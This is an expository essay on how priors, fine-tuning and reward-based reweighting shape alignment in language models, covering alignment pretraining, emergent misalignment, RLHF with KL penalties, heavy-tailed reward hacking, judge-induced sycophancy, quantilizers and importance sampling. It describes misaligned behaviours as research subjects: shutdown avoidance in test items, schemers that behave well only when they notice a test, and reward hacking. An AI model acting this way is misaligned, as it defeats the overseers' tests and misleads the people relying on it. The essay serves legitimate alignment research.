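In one experiment, agents were trained to find cheese in an open 11 by 11 grid. In a share α of episodes the cheese could be anywhere, and in the rest it was in the top left corner. The agents usually went through three stages. They first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and collected the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. With α = 0.6, the average estimates of the complexity measure λ for these stages were 28, 126 and 329. The intended behaviour was therefore the most complex, and an agent whose training stopped during the second stage would have the wrong goal.

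An agent that heads for the corner loses reward only when the cheese is elsewhere, so its regret is proportional to α. Suppose the difference in λ is 203, as between the last two stages, and the difference in regret is 0.1. The critical number of episodes is then about 20,000. If α were ten times smaller, the critical number would be about 252,000. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula omits smaller terms and Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely SGD follows their posterior. Their experiments used values of α between 0.4 and 0.7, so they don't show what happens when separating levels are rare.

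### Choosing training levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found in their three games that standard training can settle on the wrong goal when separating levels are rare. Their remedy, minimax regret, uses a program to choose the levels on which the agent's regret is highest and trains the agent on those. This reweights the training levels automatically, without anyone having to know in advance what the wrong goal might be.

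Standard training limits only the average regret, which rare levels hardly affect. Suppose instead that training stops when the agent's worst-case regret is within some tolerance ε of the lowest possible. An agent that can see the whole level could act optimally on each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. The regret is then at most ε on every level, and therefore on every mixture of levels, however rare the separating levels were in the original data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for an idealised version of the method.

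Their practical versions keep a store of levels. Sometimes the program draws new levels from the original distribution and estimates the agent's regret on them. At other times it trains the agent on stored levels. It keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret. A more advanced version also makes random edits to stored levels.

In most of the experiments, the method increased the share of separating levels, which explains why agents could learn the intended goal where standard training failed. But a program cannot select levels it never encounters, so when the original distribution had no separating levels, the method worked only if the edits could create them.

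The program usually has to estimate the best possible score on each level, for example from the agent's highest score on it so far. This failed in the most complex of the three games, where agents collect keys to open chests. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the separating levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents rarely scored high on the separating levels by chance, so the best possible score was hard to estimate and the program did not reliably select those levels.

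*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows another weakness. When an agent cannot reduce its regret on some levels any further, the program keeps choosing those levels, and learning stagnates even if the agent could still improve on others. The paper's refined method continues training on the other levels.

Minimax regret also depends on the reward being correct in the separating levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. If so, a program that seeks out those levels could train the agent more heavily on the mistake.

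## Can the starting distribution be changed instead, and does the change last?

Without examples that separate an aligned network from a misaligned one, the odds between the two depend on the prior, so a developer might try to change the prior. Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching a network to predict a very large amount of text. Midtraining continues with a smaller, selected set of texts. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, partly by fine-tuning it on example answers. Because each stage starts from the weights that the last one produced, pretraining acts as the prior for the later stages, and a developer can change that prior without a new way of initialising the weights.

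### Where this picture is exact

The picture is exact for Bayesian updating. Suppose the first stage has n₁ examples with average loss L₁(w), and the second has n₂ examples with average loss L₂(w). If the posterior from the first stage is the prior for the second, the final distribution is

Q(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(−n₁L₁(w)) · exp(−n₂L₂(w))

This is the same posterior we would get from all the data at once. In the eight-setting network, the probability of the setting that copies x1 starts at 12.5 per cent and rises to 37.5 per cent after the example (1, 0), 59.6 per cent after (0, 1) and 84.4 per cent after (1, 1). Any other order gives the same final figure. The first stage's data also continue to affect the posterior however many examples follow, because their factor stays in the product.

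Ordinary training with SGD passes on one setting of the weights instead of a distribution, and the fine-tuning loss usually has no term for the pretraining text. Without that term, pretraining affects the result only through where fine-tuning starts and how far it moves. Some post-training also reweights a model's outputs by a reward, which is not a likelihood. For real models, "pretraining is the prior" is therefore an analogy, and only experiments can show how far it holds.

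### Changing what the pretraining text contains about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models behave worse because their training text contains so many descriptions of AI behaving badly. They define the "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. Unlike P, which is a distribution over networks, the alignment prior is a distribution over one network's outputs.

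The experiment compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One version used the text unchanged. For another, a list of blocked terms was used to replace most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, with other documents. The other two used the unchanged text plus synthetic documents, amounting to about 1 per cent of the data, such as news articles and film summaries in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned action in one set of these documents and the aligned action in the other.

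The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown, would serve many different goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not those in the 1,503 based on a textbook. This table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. For the last column, a prompt told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

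| Pretraining text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The aligned documents lowered the odds of a misaligned answer by a factor of about eight, or 2.1 nats. After post-training, with a prompt stating only that the model was an AI assistant, the model trained without these documents gave misaligned answers 41 per cent of the time and the model trained with them 12 per cent, a gap of 1.6 nats in log-odds. The gap would have stayed at 2.1 nats if post-training had multiplied both models' odds by the same factor. Most of the difference survived, though the comparison is rough because these rates are averages over many questions.

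The third row fits the analogy less well, because the model with extra misaligned examples started with the highest rate and finished below the unchanged model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added the misaligned documents only in midtraining or later, the rate after post-training was about 42 per cent, higher than the unchanged model's.

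Timing mattered for the aligned documents too. About 5.5 billion tokens of them spread throughout training brought the base model's rate down to 9 per cent, while half a billion tokens at the end brought it down to 1 per cent. A Bayesian learner would not respond more strongly to a tenth as much data just because it came last. After post-training, when the prompt gave only instructions for answering, the rate was slightly higher with the documents at the end (15 per cent) than with those spread throughout (13 per cent).

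### Objections to the study

One commenter on a forum post about the study, also titled *alignment pretraining*, suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions. The study partly supports this, since stories about virtuous AI characters in other settings worked much less well. The results on the textbook questions count against it, because no document covered those scenarios, though the questions share the two-option format. Another commenter thought the method would be better at hiding early signs of misalignment than at preventing actual misalignment. On this view, a capable agent with goals has reasons to seek power whether or not its training text describes AI doing so.

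OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is a harder test. OpenAI trained copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of either the aligned or the misaligned documents. It then trained them to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models still came out in the expected order, but with smaller differences. On more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents usually gave similar results, both at least as good as those of a model trained on neither. On agentic tasks, all three models averaged about the same. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model. If so, how the AI behaves in the documents matters less than whether they discuss alignment.

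A deeper objection is that pretraining cannot change the odds between two hypotheses that predict all its text equally well (the tie result). Suppose one network is aligned, and another would pursue its own aims once it had overwhelming evidence that nobody could stop it. If the text contains no such evidence, even a million stories about loyal AI need not favour either network.

This objection doesn't contradict the measured effects, because "hypothesis" can mean either a character the model imitates or a network with aims of its own. A base model can imitate many characters, and the text it is trained on affects how probable each one is. Stories can even help distinguish an honest AI character from a treacherous one. If the treacherous character would betray people in 1 per cent of stories that give it the chance, each such story in which the AI stays loyal shifts the odds by 0.01 nats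 towards the honest character. The shift shrinks as the treacherous character becomes more patient, and it is zero for one that would never act in any story people write. The tests measure which character the model imitates when prompted as an assistant. They don't show whether the network itself has aims that differ from the character's.

### A prior against a few conflicting examples

Changing the prior should matter most when later data fit several possible models equally well. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand.

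In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how much conflicting data such an effect can withstand. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Before fine-tuning, one model trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another trained on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. Both were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the two later differed, the first model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

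The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite rule. The first model's rate of following the charter fell to 13 per cent, and the second's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell to 46 per cent. In conversation, the first model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

A likelihood calculation helps explain how fewer than 100,000 tokens outweighed 190 million. If a network that follows the charter gives the cheapest crew a probability of 5 per cent, each conflicting example lowers its log-likelihood by about 3 nats relative to a network that always picks on price, or about 490 nats over the 164 examples. The midtraining documents can offset this only where the two networks predict them differently. A network that has learned the charter but picks on price can predict text about the charter just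 as well, so even a large number of tokens can make a weak prior about behaviour.

The effect of midtraining also carried over only partly to rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. In the main model, GLM-4.5-Air, midtraining raised compliance with two such rules from 19 to 53 per cent. In a version of Gemma 4, midtraining on the charter raised compliance with it by 34 percentage points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions once, in a simple setting, and expect AI companies to have better methods than theirs.

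### Narrow and general misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misaligned on many unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. All four of Tice and colleagues' models developed it after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, so the aligned documents did not protect against it.

The forum post *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy* describes an attempt to teach a chat model to give bad medical advice without making it misaligned more generally. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of such advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't help much. The general misalignment still appeared when a sixth of the data was bad advice. When the researchers diluted the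 bad advice enough to remove the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

They succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on questions about other subjects. This penalty compares distributions over text, not over weights. When it was strong enough, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

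To find out why the penalty was necessary, the researchers compared the two solutions. The general one had a lower loss on the medical training data, even though it changed the model's weights less. Its loss also rose more slowly when they added random noise to those changes. If we treat the chat model's weights as the centre of a Gaussian prior, the general solution's smaller change gives it a higher prior density as well as a higher likelihood. Its tolerance of noise suggests that it also fills more of the nearby weight space.

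General misalignment has a lower loss even on data that are entirely medical, which is odd. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers and a commenter suggested that the narrow solution requires the model to classify each question as medical or not. A question about jaw pain might count as dental. If the model assigns a 95 per cent probability that a question calls for bad advice, the remaining uncertainty adds about 0.05 nats to the loss on that question. If it misclassifies one question in a hundred and gives the harmful answer a probability of only 0.001, that adds another 0.07 nats to the average loss. A model that always gives bad advice avoids both losses. Nobody in the discussion had tested this explanation.

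Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a better-aligned solution another way, by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong example of one with a similar or lower training loss. They could also use the model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This is evidence that the starting point shapes how narrow data generalise, though *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason as still contested.

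### Removing the penalty

When the researchers removed the KL penalty from the narrow model and continued training on the same medical data, it became generally misaligned. A simple example shows why. Suppose w measures how far the harmful behaviour spreads to other subjects, the training loss is (w − 1)², and the penalty is 9w². Their sum is lowest at w = 0.1, where the penalty exactly cancels the training loss's upward pull on w. Without the penalty, training moves w to 1.

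A developer therefore needs to know whether an aligned model would stay aligned without whatever produced its alignment. A property persists if the remaining loss favours it or is unaffected by it, but one that depends on a continuing penalty disappears when training continues without that penalty. Testing behaviour alone can't distinguish these cases. With a weaker penalty, some of the models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but scaling up their fine-tuned weights revealed general misalignment that the penalty had kept too weak to show.

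A change to the starting distribution survives further training more easily when the new loss is unrelated to alignment than when it favours misaligned behaviour. Tice and colleagues continued training their finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, which had little to do with alignment. The models' misalignment rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them. The earlier forum post had reported that some of the models returned to their pretraining rates, but this larger test found no such reversion. The emergent misalignment data, by contrast, favoured harmful answers, and the effects of aligned pretraining did not survive training on it.

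### Why later fine-tuning can undo alignment

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive a formula for how each step of supervised fine-tuning changes S, the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. The full formula adds up contributions from every token and includes a measure of how much training on one text affects another. The formula is simpler for a model that chooses one reply from a fixed list, if training on a reply directly changes only that reply's score.

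Let u(y) be the share of reply y among the model's aligned replies, v(y) its share among the misaligned ones, and p(y) its frequency in the training data. One small step then changes the log odds of an aligned answer by the learning rate times the sum of two terms:

driving force = Σ p(y) · (u(y) − v(y))

rebound force = −S · Σ u(y)² + (1 − S) · Σ v(y)²

The driving force is positive when the data resemble the model's aligned replies more than its misaligned ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current outputs. It arises because each training step raises the scores of the replies in the data but also lowers the score of every reply in proportion to its current probability. The two forces cancel when the model's outputs match the data exactly.

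Suppose S is 0.9, every aligned reply is the same stock refusal, and the misaligned replies are spread evenly over ten possibilities. The rebound force is −0.89. If the aligned replies were also spread evenly over ten possibilities, it would be only −0.08. In both cases, continued training on the aligned data offsets the rebound. If the data change, that offset disappears and S falls, and it falls further if the new data contain misaligned replies. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a misaligned model. This simplified formula doesn't include the pretrained model, so it explains why a narrow habit is easy to disturb but not why a model should return to its earlier behaviour in particular.

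Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters towards safe answers and then towards unsafe ones. The models quickly returned to about their original level of safety, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. Models first trained to be misaligned recovered just as fast when they were then trained on harmless data. As the theory predicts, models trained on more varied safe answers became safer and lost that safety more slowly, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Variety may also help explain why Tice and colleagues saw no reversion, since their post-training used over two million varied conversations, but nobody has tested this.

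In the third stage of the experiments, Huang and colleagues took models whose scores had returned to about the original level and trained them on the original data again. Models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster. According to the theory, reversal can make aligned replies rare without erasing the differences in probability among them. Suppose S has fallen to 0.1 and the data consist of one particular refusal. If that refusal still makes up 80 per cent of the model's aligned replies, the two forces add up to 0.83. If the aligned replies are instead spread evenly over ten, the forces add up to 0.18, so the log odds recover less than a quarter as fast.

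This effect also applies to harmful behaviour. Training on harmless data appeared to remove a model's emergent misalignment, but it returned within a few steps of harmful training. Two models can therefore have the same S and respond very differently to the next stage.

Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so their experiments show only that the behaviour is consistent with the theory. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they leave extending it to methods based on human feedback for later work. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length explained most of the almost immediate recovery from emergent misalignment that a small number of aligned examples seemed to produce. After correcting for length, its experiments still produced repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

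## What if the reweighting rewards a measurable stand-in for alignment?

Whether a network is aligned depends partly on how it would act in situations nobody has tried, so developers can't observe alignment directly. A reweighting meant to favour aligned networks has to use something measurable instead, such as a test result or a reward. This makes high-scoring networks likely, but whether it also makes aligned networks likely depends on which unaligned networks also score high.

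### Screening trained networks

Suppose a developer trains 10,000 networks, of which 1 per cent are aligned, and keeps those that pass a test. All the aligned networks pass, but so do 5 per cent of the rest. The developer keeps 100 aligned networks and 495 others, so a network that passes is aligned with probability 100/595, or about 17 per cent.

The test has multiplied the odds of alignment by 20, which is 3 nats. If a second test also passes 5 per cent of unaligned networks, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, about 25 of the 495 unaligned networks that passed the first test pass the second, and the probability of alignment rises to about 80 per cent. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, all 495 pass again and the probability stays at 17 per cent. If half of them pass, it rises to 29 per cent.

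With enough independent tests, screening could overcome almost any prior. About 770 tests would bring a property with a prior probability of 10^−1000 to even odds, provided that at least one of the developer's networks had the property. But tests are hard to make independent when some networks can recognise them. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 networks are unaligned but behave well whenever they notice a test, as Carlsmith's schemers would. If they notice every time, no number of tests can raise the probability of alignment above 100/150, or two thirds.

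### Reweighting a model's outputs

Developers also use scores to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores a language model's outputs and training raises the average score. Without any other term in the objective, the best model would produce the single highest-scoring output every time, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀. Training then looks for the model π that maximises

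E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the trade-off that the Bayesian posterior solves, with outputs in place of weights and reward in place of minus the loss. The optimum is therefore an exponential tilt of the original model, with strength 1/β:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

for each output y. The identity that picked out the posterior as the best trade-off now becomes

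E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for agents that take many steps.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this view, fine-tuning can fail either because the target distribution is wrong or because training doesn't reach it. But the analogy makes the reward look more trustworthy than it is, because a likelihood comes from data, while this "evidence" is a reward model's estimate. β sets how much weight that estimate gets.

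*GARDO* (2025) shows how reweighting can amplify a reward model's errors. If two outputs are equally likely under the original model, their relative likelihood under π* depends only on the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.1, a difference of 1 makes the higher-reward output about 22,000 times as likely as the other, even if the reward model has ranked them wrongly.

Repeated training can strengthen the tilt even if β stays fixed. If each round measures the penalty from the previous round's model, the exponents add, so ten rounds at β = 1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.1. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) finds that outputs then concentrate on whatever scores highest, unless some term keeps the model close to the original model.

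### Different weights can produce the same outputs

The target π* is a distribution over outputs, so it does not determine the weights. The formula sets a separate target for each prompt used in training and no target for any other prompt. A network that matches the target on every training prompt gets the best possible score, even if it would behave quite differently after reading a message that showed training was over. The penalty is also the same for this network as for one that matches the same targets and would not change its behavior, because it is calculated from outputs on the training prompts.

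A developer could instead tilt the prior over weights by each network's average reward. In the resulting distribution, solutions that fill more of weight space would get a larger share of the probability. Training with a KL penalty on outputs has a different objective, which doesn't depend on how many weight settings produce a given behaviour. Korbak and colleagues also note that there may be no setting of the model's weights that produces π*.

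### Rewards with rare, extreme errors

The KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from a faulty reward by keeping the model near outputs that the reward model scores accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The result depends on how often extreme rewards occur under the original model. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

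Suppose we choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all outputs with a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs then add at least about c to the average reward, however large t is. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the KL divergence from the original model approaches zero as t grows. We can therefore make the average reward as high as we like while keeping the KL divergence close to zero.

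In the table, c is 10, so the reweighting in each row raises the average reward by at least 10. The chance of a reward above t is t^−3 in the heavy-tailed case and e^−t in the light-tailed one. The last column uses the Rényi divergence of order 2, which gives more weight than KL does to outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor.

| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Rényi order 2, heavy tail |
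|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

In the bottom row, the heavy-tailed model behaves as it did before except for one output in 100,000, which has a very large reward. If the true value is light-tailed, a KL divergence this small barely changes its average, so nearly all of the gain in measured reward is error. With the light-tailed reward, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

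With a heavy-tailed reward, the formula for π* also fails, because Z is infinite for every β. No model is optimal, since another can always score higher. The model that training reaches depends on the training procedure, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence both growing is more likely than the divergence shrinking to zero.

The result is much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Since exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), tilting by the measured reward tilts the true value V and the error X separately. The true value rises exactly as it would under a perfect reward, and the only loss is the extra KL divergence from tilting the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, its average under the optimal model grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

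Real reward errors are probably not independent of true value, and an assumption weaker than independence may not be enough. In one of their examples, the true value V follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V, so the reward is unbiased. But almost all extreme rewards come from outputs with V between −1 and 1, so selecting for ever higher reward never raises the average of V much above 1.

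They examined two openly available reward models to find out how heavy the tails are in practice. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set of results on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from one of the models. A chatbot that used the best text they found for 1 per cent of its outputs would be 13 nats from the original, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out worse cases.

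A developer can prevent unlimited growth by capping the reward, but this changes the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to care about very large gains or losses. A developer can also change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. The table's last column suggests why. As the extreme outputs get rarer, the Rényi divergence needed to exploit them rises, whereas the KL divergence falls. Limiting the Rényi divergence restricts how far the measured reward can grow, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate.

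### Rare outputs that a judge overrates

Even a bounded reward can cause serious harm if its errors are concentrated in rare outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that gives a good output with probability 1 − ε and one of many bad outputs otherwise. A judge, usually another language model, mistakenly scores the bad outputs higher by γ. Tilting then multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(γ/β). With ε = 1 per cent, γ = 1 and β = 0.25, the share of bad outputs rises to about 36 per cent. A developer who checks the judge on 50 outputs sampled from the original model may miss the mistake, because there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them is bad.

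They found the same pattern in a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. A language model answered 58 trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and it agreed with the user 3.1 per cent of the time. The judge rewarded agreement. Because the researchers allowed only two answers to each question, they could calculate the tilted distribution exactly. With β = 0.25, the model agreed with the wrong answer 37.7 per cent of the time. This fits the definition of reward hacking in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), under which a model hacks its reward when its true reward falls below that of the model it started from.

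An obvious remedy is to have experts label some outputs and use the labels to correct the judge before training. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that its success depends heavily on which outputs the experts label. They replaced the judge's score with the true one wherever they had a label. After 256 labels on the model's own typical answers, only about eight of which would be wrong, the tilted error rate was still above 33 per cent. They then drew answers from what they call the envelope, a distribution that gives each output a probability proportional to the highest one it could have after training on any reward close to the judge's. Half of these answers were wrong, and 256 labels brought the error rate down to 2.1 per cent.

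In a more realistic experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. The researchers used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions and then trained the model.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
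|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

A stronger language model supplied the labels and quality scores in place of physicians, so any errors it shares with the judge would not show up. The theory also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which developers usually can't check. Still, the experiments support looking for a judge's mistakes among the outputs that training on the judge's reward would make common.

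True labels can also help a developer choose how strongly to tilt. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, paired artificial judges of varying accuracy with a model that answered 63 per cent of multiple-choice science questions correctly. Following a judge alone gave exactly that judge's accuracy, however poor. When they used 200 labelled questions to set the weights, an unreliable judge received little weight, and one that was usually wrong received a negative weight. The questions had at most five possible answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method catches errors on very rare outputs.

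### Capping the reweighting

A stricter safeguard is to limit how much more likely any single outcome can become. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the best fraction q of the distribution, in proportion to their base probabilities. No action becomes more than M = 1/q times as likely as before. Among all reweightings with this limit, the quantilizer has the highest average score because it gives the largest permitted factor to the best actions.

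The limit protects against harms that the score leaves out. If an action drawn from the base distribution has a one in a million chance of being catastrophic, a quantilizer with M = 10 raises that chance to at most one in 100,000. Its expected harm is at most ten times the base distribution's, however harm is measured, provided the measure is never negative. In the sycophancy test, the tilt raised the average error rate to 37.7 per cent, while a cap of M = 4 on each question would have kept it at or below 12.4 per cent.

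The cap limits good outcomes as strictly as bad ones. To raise a property's probability from p to one half, M must be at least 1/(2p). The cap then gives no protection against any harm whose base probability is 2p or more, since M times that probability is at least 1. A cap loose enough to make a very rare property common also allows equally rare harms to become common.

The forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human would. A base distribution made by imitating human attempts would almost never produce a correct solution, and neither would the quantilizer unless its cap was very loose. The post also shows how quantilizers relate to KL penalties. The optimum is the exponential tilt if we penalise the Rényi divergence of order 1, which is KL, and a quantilizer if we penalise the divergence of infinite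 order, which is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. Orders in between give optima between these two.

MIRI also notes that the guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe and that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated decisions. For example, two separate choices with M = 10 can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely. If the same cap applied to each token of a language model's 500-token answer, that answer could become 10^500 times as likely. The cap would have to cover the whole answer to provide much protection.

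### Behaviour that distillation has removed

Every tilt multiplies the original model's probabilities, so its success depends on what that model can already do. Developers often distil a large model, training a smaller one to imitate it, and then align the smaller model because it is cheaper to train. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that developers should align first. Distillation tends to keep common behaviours and lose rare ones, including some a developer may want.

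They describe two obstacles to getting such a behaviour back. The model rarely produces it, so training has few chances to reward it. When it does appear, the KL penalty counts against it, because the penalty includes the logarithm of how much more likely the output has become.

Suppose the larger model gives a desirable answer with probability 10^−6, and distilling it into a smaller model reduces this to 10^−20. With β = 0.1, the answer needs a reward 1.4 higher than all the others to reach even odds in the larger model, and 4.6 higher in the distilled one. The extra reward might be manageable, but the distilled model would almost certainly never give the answer in ten million samples, whereas the larger model would give it about ten times. Training could then raise the answer's probability in the distilled model only indirectly, by rewarding other answers that resemble it.

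Cha and Cho make a similar argument about direct preference optimisation, which aims for the same tilted target but trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They say the training signal nearly vanishes when the original model strongly prefers the worse answer. This isn't true at the start of training, when the model still equals the original and the signal is at half its maximum strength. The signal fades only after the model has moved some way towards the better answer, though that answer may still be rare at that point.

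Their clearest experiment used points on a plane instead of text. The true distribution had eight clusters, a larger model covered six of them, and the model distilled from it covered three or four. The reward favoured one cluster. Over 20 runs at each setting, aligning the larger model before distilling it gave higher rewards and more consistent results than distilling first. Training the distilled model for longer did not remove this difference.

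They also compared the two orders using language models with 360 million and 135 million parameters. Aligning first again gave higher rewards, but this is weaker evidence about rare behaviour because the reward was higher for text resembling the larger model's most typical outputs, and the align-first method used a larger model during alignment. Distilling last can also remove rare behaviour that the model learned during alignment, such as the right response to an unusual emergency.

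## Can a computer reach a region that the new distribution makes likely?

We can write down a distribution that makes a rare property likely without having a way to draw from it. A computer can calculate the prior density times the likelihood for any setting of the weights. To draw from the posterior, it must also find the settings where that product is large, and these may fill a tiny part of weight space.

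The difficulty of sampling depends on whether the variables are independent, as well as on the KL divergence. Tilting the 100 coin flips gave a KL divergence of 19.3 nats, but we can still sample from the result by flipping the biased coin, because the tilted flips are independent. Under a posterior, the probability of one weight depends on the others, so we can't draw each weight separately in this way.

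### Reweighting samples from the prior

Importance sampling works for any Q that we can evaluate. We draw n settings from P, give each the weight Q(w)/P(w), and use weighted averages to estimate averages under Q. For a posterior, the weight is the likelihood, up to a constant. Picking one of the n settings with probability proportional to its weight gives an approximate draw from Q.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that reaching the region that the new distribution Q makes likely takes roughly exp(KL(Q‖P)) draws from the original distribution P. At a typical draw from Q, the ratio Q/P is about e^KL, so the region that holds most of Q has a probability of about e^−KL under P. A KL divergence of 20 nats therefore requires about 485 million draws, which is feasible if each draw takes little compute, but 2,000 nats requires about 10^869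 draws, which is infeasible.

The result holds only to within a few times the spread of ln(Q/P) under Q, which is 5.5 nats for the tilted coin. The true requirement could therefore differ from the formula's 235 million draws by a factor of several hundred. The formula is still much better than the traditional calculation from the variance of the weights, which gives 23 trillion.

The formula fails badly when ln(Q/P) takes very different values in different parts of Q. Tilting by membership of A, the set of sequences with 80 or more heads, gave A a probability of 0.56, with KL(Q‖P) = 11.2 nats. The formula gives 73,000 draws, but that many draws have only about one chance in 25,000 of including any member of A. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sample is large enough exactly when the number of draws is large compared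 with Q/P at almost every draw from Q. In this example, Q/P is about a billion for more than half of Q, so 73,000 draws are far too few.

A sample can be too small without showing any sign of it. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking that the largest weight is a small share of the total, but they also describe a case in which this check fails. Suppose P is uniform over N points, and Q puts just over half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Until a draw lands on that one point, all the weights are equal, so the sample can pass the check while missing more than half of Q's probability.

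Importance sampling needs far fewer samples when we can draw from a distribution close to the target. To estimate the probability of 80 or more heads to within about 10 per cent, we would need about 180 billion sequences from the fair coin, but only about 500 from the tilted coin, each weighted by P/Q to correct for the tilt.

### Going in stages

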